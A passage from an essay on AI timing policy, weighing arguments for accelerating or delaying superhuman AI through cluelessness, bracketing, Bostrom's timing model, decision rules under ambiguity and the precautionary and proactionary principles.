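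A company therefore has little control over the date, but Anthropic's pause may have achieved more than a delay. It gives the company six weeks to improve its security and alignment, while the world waits only about three extra days for dangerous capabilities. At the 0.1% annual background risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, those three days add about 0.0008% to the danger. If a transition now has an even chance of going well, the six weeks of work only has to raise that chance to 50.0004% to be worthwhile. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell what the time will achieve, and one commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company was simply between training runs anyway. But if the work does any good, Anthropic will have changed the character of its next model considerably more than the date of the transition,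 which is the reverse of what the inevitability premise implies.

The same limits apply to people who want to speed up the transition. A company that leads by three months can bring it forward by about three months at most, unless its rivals learn from it and speed up too. If an engineer joins that company because the technology is coming anyway, then by the same reasoning, joining has almost no effect on when it comes.

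## If the far future is unpredictable, should near-term benefits decide?

Barnett (2026), one of Mechanize's founders, also has an argument for speed that doesn't depend on anything about AI being inevitable. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he argues that nobody can predict how hurrying or delaying AI would change the next billion years, so people should decide by the effects they can predict. He expects these effects, mainly better medicine and higher incomes for people now alive, to be enormous. He points out that people already reason this way about everything else. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, and hardly anyone would accept a catastrophic war because of a calculation that it would do more good than harm over a billion years.

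This is the most careful form of the speed argument. It gives a reason to prefer an early date without assuming that the far future will go well. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. In an earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, he thought that people now alive should prefer acceleration if the risk was fairly low, "such as below 15%", and that delay would be rational if the risk was high. In 2024, he had already called benefits such as curing ageing "commensurate with the downside potential of existential risks" in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*.

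### How many people would a delay fail to save?

Barnett writes that nearly a billion people would die during a ten-year delay, but at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 620 million. We can compare these figures with the number of people that a safer transition would save, on average, out of the about eight billion now alive.

| Length of delay | Deaths in that time | Cut in extinction risk that would save as many people |
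|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.8 points |
| Ten years | 620 million | 7.8 points |

Barnett classifies both of his examples correctly. A ten-percentage-point cut in the risk saves 800 million people on average, far more than die in a year, while a one-point cut saves 80 million, far fewer than die in a decade.

The death counts overstate the harm of delay, because they assume that AI would prevent every death. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, noted that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval even if AI invents them instantly. This lag matters less than it seems to. If medicine arrives seven years after the transition, people who die in those seven years can't be saved either way, but a ten-year delay still leaves those who die in the next ten years without it. The overstatement would matter more if superhuman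 AI cured many diseases but not ageing. Most of the people it saved would then be old and gain a few years each, whereas extinction would take decades of life from every child.

Delay would also do less harm if weaker AI could do the medical work in the meantime. Barnett doubts that it could. He argues that medicine depends on whole industries (MRI scanners, for example, needed plants to liquefy helium), so progress requires general-purpose AI agents that can do most kinds of work. He thinks the abilities that make those agents useful also make them dangerous.

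A more basic difficulty is that these benefits come after the transition, and the speed argument assumes that nobody can predict what happens then. "You can't claim cluelessness on the harms and then assume the benefits are guaranteed," Guthmann wrote. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggested that prediction is limited by the amount of change, not the number of years. If growth became ten times faster, he would expect people to be able to foresee events a few years ahead instead of a few decades.

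Barnett answers that any AI capable of killing everyone would also be capable of transforming medicine. That's probably true, but it only concerns what the AI could do. To count the cures as a benefit, we have to multiply their value by the chance that the AI would provide them, and the speed argument starts from the premise that no one can justify a figure for that chance.

### Do the long-run effects cancel?

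Even if we can count the near-term benefits, we need a reason to base our decision on them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is an ancestor of Hitler. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences.

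Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 by distinguishing two problems. Helping someone across the road might cause a tyrant's birth centuries later, or prevent one. You have no reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel and you can go by the good you can foresee. She called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, you have reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them. For example, buying bed nets saves children from malaria, but it may also change population growth, and there are serious arguments both that this would help later generations and that it would harm them.

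The long-run effects of delaying AI are of the complex kind. More time might produce better alignment, or it might let a dictatorship catch up. Not knowing which is more likely doesn't justify treating them as equally likely, so the effects don't cancel. Anyone who wants near-term benefits to decide the question has to justify setting the long-run effects aside.

Tyler Cowen has tried to do this for large benefits. In his 2018 book "Stubborn Attachments", he compares long-run uncertainty to froth and argues that a big enough gain stands above it. He has in mind sustained economic growth, subject to strong protections for human rights. Growth matters to him because it compounds. Over a century, income rises about sevenfold at 2% a year but less than threefold at 1%.

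The test of size makes sense if we treat the far-off effects as a range. A near-term gain of 10 decides the question if those effects lie between −5 and 5, but not if they lie between −1,000 and 1,000. Even 620 million lives may not be enough to decide it, because the transition could affect everyone who lives afterwards.

The book also supports speed less than one might expect from Cowen's later essay. Cowen gives people in the distant future nearly as much weight as people today, and he wants growth to be sustainable and civilisation to be stable. Anyone who cares about growth compounding for centuries should therefore worry about extinction more than Barnett does, for the reason Bostrom gave in "Astronomical Waste".

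### When can we set effects aside?

*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a philosophy paper by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), has since set out a rule for setting effects aside. It illustrates the problem with a choice Andreas Mogensen used to argue that people who care equally about everyone, near and far, are clueless about ordinary charity. A donor can buy bed nets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Future generations get 50 if the world's resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor buys nets.

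The wish is then worth 6 in total, while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15. Neither is clearly better. But if we look only at the two children, the nets are better by 10 to 1. Kollin and colleagues think the donor may "bracket" (leave out) future generations and buy the nets.

Jesse Clifton, one of the four philosophers, explains the rule in an informal overview, also called *Bracketing Cluelessness*. A group of people affected by the choice counts only if the same option is better for the group as a whole under every reasonable set of probabilities, and if adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear. One option is better overall if it is better for every group that meets both conditions. When the better option differs between such groups, bracketing does not determine which to choose.

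So bracketing doesn't let us ignore extinction, or any other effect just because it is distant or speculative. If AI killed everyone soon after the transition, most of the victims would be people alive today, the people Barnett wants to help. A reader made this point in a comment on Clifton's overview, saying that one can't bracket out AI risk when buying bed nets if AI may soon kill the children who sleep under them.

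Applying the rule to a ten-year delay shows how much this matters. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that ten years of preparation would lower it by between 1 and 15 percentage points, and that a successful transition would immediately end death from disease and ageing. For simplicity, we treat the people who would die during the delay as one group and everyone else now alive as another.

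| People affected | Better option | Extra people it saves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The 620 million who would die during the delay | Go now | about 500 million |
| The other 7.4 billion now alive | Delay | 74 million to 1.1 billion |
| All eight billion | Unclear | up to 420 million by going now, or up to 610 million by delaying |
| Future generations | Unclear | unknown |

If adding future generations to either of the first two groups makes the comparison unclear, both groups count, and they disagree about whether to go now or delay, so bracketing the far future doesn't settle the question. It would favour going now if everyone could agree that ten years of preparation would lower the risk by less than about 6.7 points, and delay if they could agree that it would lower the risk by more.

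This leaves room for the speed argument. Another participant in the discussion under Clifton's overview doubted that anyone knows whether efforts to reduce AI risk lower it or raise it. Suppose a ten-year delay could change a 20% risk by up to five percentage points in either direction. Going ahead now would then be better for people alive today as a whole, even though nobody knows whether delay would make the transition safer. This is probably the closest anyone can get to a sound argument from ignorance to speed. But it still requires knowing that ten years of work couldn't remove more than a third of the risk, and someone truly ignorant about the transition has no grounds for that limit.

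It also relies on being clueless about future generations. If every reasonable set of probabilities agrees that human extinction would make the far future worse and that delay makes extinction less likely, nobody may bracket the far future at all. Barnett's reply is that AI differs from an asteroid. Machines that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, which might be as valuable as ours, and he thinks those who assume otherwise are favouring their own species. (Toby Tremlett of the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that someone might use AI to make a lethal disease before machines could run the power stations without us. Then nothing would replace humanity.)

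David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, objected that a machine civilisation is very unlikely to be worth exactly as much as a human one, so who controls the future must matter enormously. Barnett answered that people will probably lose control eventually, and preventing it now would only postpone it. Denkenberger replied that even a small chance of keeping control permanently makes the stakes astronomical. He's right that the effects needn't fade, but they could be enormous without anyone knowing which outcome is better, and bracketing is meant for such cases. Rejecting bracketing here also requires a reason to think that humans would do more good with the future than the machines that replaced them. Many people think humans obviously would, since such machines might feel nothing or care about nothing worthwhile.

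The theory is new and has problems. Its advice can depend on whether we group effects by person or by region of space and time. It can also rank three options in a circle, so that each is better than the next. Clifton says he and his colleagues don't yet have a satisfactory account of when to gather information that might change a later choice. He also isn't fully convinced by bracketing.

Another version compares the options for each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the rest. In the AI example, if delay might raise or lower the risk, this would leave only the people due to die during the delay, and their interests alone would settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues reject this version because it can favour an option that is worse overall in every possible state of the world. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a later essay, defends it.

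### What date would suit people now alive?

The table above covers only two dates. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out the best date for people who already exist. His reason for leaving out future generations isn't that their interests are unknowable, but his paper is the fullest account of the considerations that remain without them.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% is the break-even point in his simplest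 model, and he doesn't recommend taking such a risk.

Next he lets people wait while safety improves. Let *x* be the risk of extinction at launch and *c* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *h* be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *k* the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Waiting slightly longer reduces the risk at a rate of *cx*. It costs *h*(1 − *x*) − *k*, because people may die before a launch that would have saved them, though they also get to live a little longer first. The two are equal when

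*x* = (*h* − *k*) / (*h* + *c*),

so people should wait until the risk has fallen to that level. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the level is about 19%. If it removes half each year, they should hold out for about 3%. If it removes only 1%, they should launch at 69%, because so many would die waiting for anything better.

The best date depends heavily on the assumptions. These are Bostrom's figures for a risk that starts at 50%, and each row adds to the assumptions in the row before.

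| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| People are mildly averse to gambling with their lives | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

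With a starting risk of 20% and safety improving by 10% a year, the first set of assumptions gives a wait of only eight months. With a starting risk of 5%, launching immediately is best. If safety work achieves nothing, launching immediately is best even with a starting risk of 95%.

The aversion to gambling is mild. If later years aren't discounted, someone with that attitude would still accept about a 93% chance of immediate death in return for a chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40, a gamble plenty of people would refuse.

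Bostrom then separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from the pause before people deploy it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally be ready in five years, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. With a starting risk of 50%, it would be best to have the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for about 16 months. With a starting risk of 80%, there is no reason to speed up, and people should wait more than two years after the system is ready before deploying it.

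The best date also depends on whose life is at stake. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early date than a healthy child, who has time to wait. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date. But a breakthrough against ageing that didn't require superintelligence could push the date back by decades, because far fewer people would die during the wait. His case for haste depends on how likely such a breakthrough is, which he doesn't estimate.

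He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful countries, strengthening military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. For these reasons he draws no policy conclusions from the model. He prefers a pause in which the leading company gives up some of its lead, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

### Should only the living count?

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters on LessWrong focused on the paper's moral standard. One objected that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He argued that the interests of existing people are one part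 of a more complicated morality, and that this part is worth studying by itself.

Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had made a potion with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of killing them all. By the simplest version of the model, they should have drunk it, and almost certainly nobody would be alive today. The later versions are more cautious, but they give no more weight to the people who would never have been born. Someone could accept that as a consequence of caring only about people who exist. It's harder to accept if we leave those people out merely because we can't predict their lives, since we can predict that extinction would prevent them from ever living.

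Barnett welcomes the focus on people now alive, but he bases his own case for speed on the empirical beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce that risk. In Bostrom's model, either belief would usually be enough to favour launching at once. Barnett argues that cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he sees the same pattern in AI systems that have become more reliable with each version.

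This is good evidence about faults that people survive. It's also a better argument for using today's AI than for hurrying to the next kind. A commenter called titotal agreed that people learn to live with technology as it spreads, but pointed out that they find it harder to adapt when everything changes very quickly. If safety comes from experience, people need time to gain that experience before they build a machine whose first serious fault they might not survive.

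## What do theories of choice under ambiguity recommend?

One way to choose without a single set of probabilities is to leave out the effects that nobody can estimate. Decision theorists have several other rules, which include every effect and use a range of probabilities. If ignorance favours an early transition, that conclusion should follow from at least one of these rules.

### Ellsberg's urn

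In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you can win $100 by betting on its colour. Would you rather bet on red or on black? And would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

Most people prefer red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. Red has a known chance of one in three, and "black or yellow" has a known chance of two in three. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three, and the chance of "red or yellow" anything from one in three to certainty.

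No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who bets on red rather than black seems to think red more likely. Adding yellow to both sides doesn't change that, so they should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg found that many reasonable people kept to their choices after thinking this over, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose own axioms these choices broke. Knight had thought that someone who didn't know the mixture in an urn would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely, but Ellsberg's subjects didn't feel obliged to.

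Ellsberg imagined a defender of the axioms objecting that your best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. The reply is that the estimate rests on very little evidence, and someone might bet small sums on it but want more protection when the stakes are high. Ellsberg didn't find either argument compelling.

### Five ways to choose

Almost everyone agrees that the first step is to discard any act that does worse than another in some cases and better in none. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that decision theory then offers only "reasonable" ways to choose among the remaining acts, and doesn't rank them.

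In the table, *V*(*A*, *p*) is the expected value of act *A* if *p* is the right set of probabilities, and *p* ranges over every set that fits the evidence.

| Rule | What to choose |
|---|---|
| Averaging | The act with the highest *V*(*A*, *p*\*), where *p*\* is a single best estimate |
| Maximin expected utility | The act with the highest min *V*(*A*, *p*) |
| Hurwicz's rule | The act with the highest *w* × min *V*(*A*, *p*) + (1 − *w*) × max *V*(*A*, *p*) |
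| Minimax regret | The act with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is the best *V*(*B*, *p*) available minus *V*(*A*, *p*) |
| Permissive rule | Any act that is at least as good as every other for at least one *p* |

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to maximin expected utility. The rule fits the usual answers to Ellsberg's questions. At worst, a bet on red wins a third of the time and a bet on black never wins, while a bet on "black or yellow" wins two-thirds of the time and a bet on "red or yellow" wins a third. By one of their axioms, if you are indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, you should be at least as happy to hedge by letting a coin decide which bet you make. The coin gives you exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever is in the urn.

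An older form of maximin ranks acts only by their worst possible outcomes, without using probabilities. It can't explain Ellsberg's results, because all four bets might pay nothing. It doesn't help with the transition either, since haste and delay could both end in catastrophe. To get advice about timing, we have to compare ranges of expected values, which requires knowing at least roughly where the ranges end.

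The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for people whose evidence is too thin for probabilities. The weight *w* expresses how pessimistic they are. At 1, the rule is the same as maximin. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his argument for looking only at the best and worst cases. One of his conditions is that splitting a possibility into two shouldn't change your preferences if the split makes no difference to the outcome of any option. This condition avoids a problem with Alexander's fifty-fifty rule, whose advice about delay people could reverse by thinking of one more way delay might help. A serious drawback of Hurwicz's rule is that it ranks two acts with the same best and worst cases as equal, even if one is much better in every case in between.

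Savage suggested minimax regret, also in 1951, because he thought maximin too gloomy. Regret is how much worse you do than you could have done with full knowledge of the probabilities. A bad case in which every act does badly causes no regret, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases.

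The permissive rule is associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a person with a range of probabilities to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. The rule permits any act that at least one member thinks best. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules, including a related one that forbids an act only if every member prefers the same alternative to it. The two rules give the same answer when there are only two options.

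### Haste or delay?

As before, haste is worth *a*, the chance that a transition now goes well, and delay is worth *s*(*a* + *g*), where *s* is the chance of surviving the wait and *g* is the gain from preparation. Suppose the background risk is 2%, so *s* is 0.98, and nobody can narrow *a* further than 0.1 to 0.9, or *g* further than 0 to 0.05. Haste is then worth between 0.1 and 0.9, and delay between 0.098 and 0.931.

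| Rule | Haste | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, with the midpoints as best estimates | 0.5 | 0.5145 | Delay |
| Maximin expected utility | 0.100 | 0.098 | Haste |
| Hurwicz's rule, with three-quarters of the weight on the worst case | 0.300 | 0.306 | Delay |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 0.047 | 0.018 | Delay |
| Permissive rule | Best if *a* = 0.9 and *g* = 0 | Best if *a* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.05 | Either |

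Maximin, the most pessimistic rule, is the only one that recommends haste. In the worst case for delay, the transition is probably doomed and preparation achieves nothing, so waiting only adds the background risk. That lowers the overall chance of success from 10% to 9.8%. The difference is small, but it is enough to favour haste because maximin depends only on the worst case. If preparation were certain to raise the transition's chance of success by at least 0.21 percentage points, maximin would recommend delay.

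Minimax regret picks delay because the most that hurrying could lose is greater than the most that waiting could lose. Haste loses at most 0.047, when *a* is 0.1 and preparation would have added five points, while delay loses at most 0.018, when *a* is 0.9 and preparation achieves nothing. Averaging must give the same answer here. With *s* fixed, the advantage of delay is 0.98*g* − 0.02*a*, so the difference between the two largest regrets is exactly twice the advantage at the midpoints.

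Delay has a slightly worse worst case and a considerably better best case, so it wins under Hurwicz's rule unless the worst case gets more than about 94% of the weight. Ellsberg instead proposed a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the estimate the more confident you are in it. With the midpoints as estimates, delay wins under this rule if the estimate gets more than about 12% of the weight.

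The smooth model of ambiguity aversion relies less on the extremes. In the version set out in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005), people work out an act's expected value under each set of probabilities, apply a function *φ* to it, and average the results, weighting each result by how plausible they find that set. If *φ* rises ever more slowly, gains at the bottom of the range count for more than equal gains at the top, which makes the person averse to ambiguity. Suppose the four combinations of the highest and lowest values of *a* and *g* are equally plausible, and *φ* is the logarithm. Haste is then as good as a known 30% chance of success, and delay as good as a known 33% chance. The gap is wider than under averaging because preparation matters most where the transition is likely to fail. The person prefers haste only if the aversion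 is extreme, with a function something like −1/*x*³⁵.

The permissive rule has a defect when people decide more than once. The encyclopedia describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. The rule permits you to refuse each bet, but refusing both gives up the guaranteed profit of 5 from taking both. A government could make a similar mistake by starting a pause and then abandoning it before the research had produced anything. The rule might allow both decisions, but the result would be worth only 0.98*a*, which is worse than hurrying from the start, whatever the value of *a*. Some philosophers accept this as a consequence of having no settled opinion, and others want a rule that applies to the whole plan.

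Minimax regret has a different problem, since adding an option the rule rejects can change its advice. Suppose someone proposes to speed up even more by publishing the design for anyone to use. If *a* is 0.9, this is worth 0.05 more than ordinary haste, and if *a* is 0.1, it is worth 0.06 less, with the difference changing steadily in between. The plan has a maximum regret of 0.107, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the maximum regret of delay to 0.068 and that of haste only to 0.05, so the rule now recommends haste. That's a good reason not to treat any one of these rules as infallible.

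### What if preparation backfires?

The choice of ranges matters more than the choice of rule. Dominitz and Manski note that, in general, a person's choice can change greatly depending on which possibilities they allow for. They warn against both "incredible certitude", which is confidence without good grounds, and a kind of nihilism in which people discard credible information. Here are the same rules with other ranges for preparation and background risk, while *a* can still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

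| Preparation gain | Background risk | Maximin | Midpoints | Minimax regret | Hurwicz's rule picks delay if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 points | 2% | Haste | Delay | Delay | the weight on the worst case is below 0.94 |
| 0.5 to 5 points | 2% | Delay | Delay | Delay | always |
| −5 to 5 points | 2% | Haste | Haste | Haste | the weight is below 0.38 |
| 0 to 5 points | 0 to 10% | Haste | Haste, barely | Haste | the weight is below 0.83 |

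If a delay could do as much harm as good, maximin, averaging and minimax regret all favour haste, because the possible gain and loss offset each other and leave only the background risk. At a background risk of 2%, minimax regret switches from delay to haste when the delay could, at worst, cause a loss of about three points. Supporters of speed and delay therefore disagree largely about the preparation gain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on pacing AI, refers to this uncertainty in its subtitle as "uncertain safety productivity".

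Uncertainty about the background risk also strengthens the case for haste in the last row, but only because the range goes up to 10%. In the worst case for delay, the transition would almost certainly have gone well without it, so waiting reduces the chance of success by a tenth and brings no benefit. If the range is 0 to 5% instead, minimax regret and the midpoints favour delay again. The estimates discussed earlier put the risk over ten years at about 1%, so anyone using the wider range needs to explain why those estimates might be much too low.

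The permissive rule allows either choice in every row, so it gives no reason to hurry, though it may accurately describe what the evidence supports.

### Is aversion to ambiguity a form of caution?

People who dislike ambiguity often seem cautious because one of their options is familiar. Ellsberg noticed that his rule would tend to favour existing practices over innovations, even when those practices were quite risky, because people think they know the odds of what they already do. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive, and that some people might prefer to reverse the rule and emphasise the hopeful possibilities.

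Suppose humanity could choose never to build superhuman machines, and everyone knew that this was worth exactly 0.3. Maximin would favour this option over both haste and delay, since neither can guarantee more than about 0.1. But people who delay still face the transition later, without knowing how likely it is to go well or how much the delay will change that. In the first set of ranges, delay is more ambiguous than haste, with a range of 0.833 against 0.8, so someone who only wants to avoid ambiguity has a slight reason to hurry.

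*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every set of probabilities, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected value is at least as high as the alternative's. In our example, neither haste nor delay is objectively rational, but haste is subjectively rational. A person may follow maximin and hurry, but they can't claim the evidence obliges everyone else to agree.

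People can also give extra weight to bad outcomes when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this risk-avoidance from ambiguity aversion. Risk-avoidance doesn't affect the choice of date in the simple model, which has only two outcomes, a good future and a catastrophe. If people knew all the probabilities, they would choose whichever date made a catastrophe less likely, whether they disliked risk or loved it.

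### What follows from complete ignorance?

So far we have assumed a lot, including that preparation can't change the chance of success by more than five points. Someone more ignorant may say only that haste and delay are each worth something between 0 and 1. If neither value constrains the other, maximin gives both options a score of 0, Hurwicz's rule gives both 1 − *w*, and both have a maximum regret of 1. The permissive rule allows either. Averaging favours speed only if the person's estimate for haste is higher, which would be an opinion about timing rather than ignorance.

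A supporter of speed can strengthen the argument by adding that waiting carries a 2% background risk. If the chance of a good transition could be anything from 0 to 1 at either date, delay is then worth at most 0.98. Hurwicz's rule narrowly favours haste unless all the weight is on the worst case. Minimax regret also favours haste, whose maximum regret is 0.98, compared with 1 for delay. Averaging favours haste too if both chances get the same estimate, but maximin still ranks the two options equally.

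Anyone who thinks we have no idea whether preparation would help should take this argument for speed seriously. But it depends on knowing something about the background risk, and it assumes that a good transition would remove that risk. It also fails if people have even a modest reason to expect preparation to help.

Complete ignorance also makes it hard to learn from evidence, a problem the encyclopedia calls belief inertia. If your range for a hypothesis goes from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence leaves it there, because the most stubborn members of your committee never change their minds. A person this ignorant about AI safety could read the results of a thousand successful experiments and learn nothing about whether safety work helps. Cowen and Verdon both change their views when the world changes, so they can't be ignorant in this sense.

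These rules need a list of possibilities, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people assessing the risks of advanced AI can't conceive of all the relevant events. We can partly avoid this problem by sorting everything into good futures and catastrophes, since an event that nobody has imagined will still end in one or the other or somewhere between. People who suspect that their list is badly incomplete should still use wider ranges for both dates, because a war that starts during a delay could surprise us as much as a new kind of machine.

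### Does the precautionary principle favour delay?

Many governments invoke the precautionary principle to deal with poorly understood dangers. Under its weak form, uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The strong form requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and it makes those who create the risk prove that their activity is safe. Developers of superhuman AI couldn't prove that at present, so the strong form seems to favour delay.

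The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so the principle forbids them all. The objection applies well to the date of the transition, because nobody can show that hurrying is safe or that humanity will survive a ten-year wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 law paper about an international obligation to regulate AI, says that an intelligence explosion "cannot be prudently ruled out". That is true and a reason to prepare for one, but preparing takes time, and nobody can prudently rule out a nuclear war during that time either.

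The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend a narrower principle, adapting conditions that John Rawls gave for using maximin. It applies when people have little or no reliable information about probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum they can guarantee, and the alternatives have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the possibilities they consider must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched disasters.

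Supporters of the speed argument already accept Gardiner's condition about probabilities, but his other conditions fail in our example. The best minimum anyone can guarantee is a 10% chance of a good transition, and people care about doing better than that. Haste, which maximin picks, can also lead to the same unacceptable outcome as delay. Gardiner's conditions therefore give us no reason to follow maximin here, and its narrow preference for haste gives little support to the speed argument.

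The conditions fit better if the question is whether to build superhuman machines at all. In Growiec and Prettner's model, for example, the more risk-averse planners have almost nothing to gain above the minimum and a great deal to lose. But this is an argument against ever making the transition unless it is extremely safe, and the argument holds only if the slower world is reasonably safe.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, denies that precaution can have a single formula. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that such practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. This approach seems sensible for AI safety too. A laboratory can limit what its systems can access, and keep a way to shut them down, without first deciding how cautious to be about the date of the transition.

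A more formal defence of precaution relies on the possibility of unforeseen outcomes. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers a choice between a well-understood option and one that is open to unpleasant surprises. It groups all unforeseen possibilities into one residual state and gives that state a weight. Its version of minimax regret favours the safe option if the weighted regret from a surprise could exceed the largest regret that playing safe could cause in the foreseen cases. Suppose the risky option is better by up to 0.02 in the foreseen cases, and the residual state has a tenth of their weight. The safe option is then favoured if a surprise could cause a regret of more than 0.2.

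If haste is the option exposed to surprises, this is a strong argument for delay, because a surprise from a superhuman machine could destroy everything. But delay may not be well understood either. A long pause might give a reckless government the lead or cause a problem nobody has thought of. A defender of delay can reasonably reply that people know more about ordinary decades than about the first day of superhuman intelligence. That is probably right, but someone who holds that nobody can know anything about either can't make this reply, because it assumes we know more about one than the other.

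### The proactionary principle

The Extropians thought that precaution was biased against progress. They discussed it at their institute's Vital Progress Summit in 2004, and Max More drew on the discussions to write an alternative, *The Proactionary Principle*. It begins by claiming that people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable, "even critical", to humanity. A later version, from 2008, says that precaution is strongly biased towards the status quo, and lists what people would miss without new technology, including food for billions more people and relief from disease and ageing.

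More's principle combines a demand to go faster with rules for setting priorities. *The Proactionary Principle*, on the institute's website, recommends giving immediate threats priority over distant ones, more certain threats priority over less certain ones, and irreversible or persistent effects priority over temporary ones. It also recommends setting a trigger for reconsidering the decision later.

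Applied to the transition, this advice supports both hurrying and waiting. Disease and ageing are certainly killing people now, which is a reason to hurry if superhuman machines would cure them. Extinction is less certain and further off, but it could never be reversed, which is a reason to wait. More says to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which is good advice for people who have probabilities but can't help someone whose argument rests on having none.

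The two principles differ mainly over who bears the burden of proof. The strong precautionary principle puts it on the people who want to build something new, while More's presumption of freedom puts it on those who want to stop them. When there is plenty of evidence, either side may be able to meet the burden. Under deep uncertainty neither can, so the side that bears the burden loses.

The bare speed argument assumes that pessimists bear the burden of proof when it goes from "nobody can show that the transition will be bad" to "so it should come sooner". If developers had to prove that the machines are safe, the same ignorance would be a reason to wait. People may have good moral or political reasons for putting the burden on one side, such as the value of freedom or the fact that many of those at risk never agreed to take part. Those reasons need their own defence, because not knowing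 what will happen doesn't determine who should bear the burden.

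## What is the option to wait worth?

The rules for choosing under ambiguity compared haste and delay by what people know today. But people who wait to launch a superhuman machine may learn something that changes their minds, and once they launch it, they may be unable to take it back. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, when they were arguing about roads and wilderness.

### A forest and a factory

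Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners could delay the road and still build it later, but they couldn't restore the forest once they had felled it. Planners often replace every unknown cost and benefit with its average. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

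Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Someone decides now whether to develop the land, and later finds out what it is worth in each state. If they have left it alone, they can then choose whichever use has turned out better. Keeping that choice open adds

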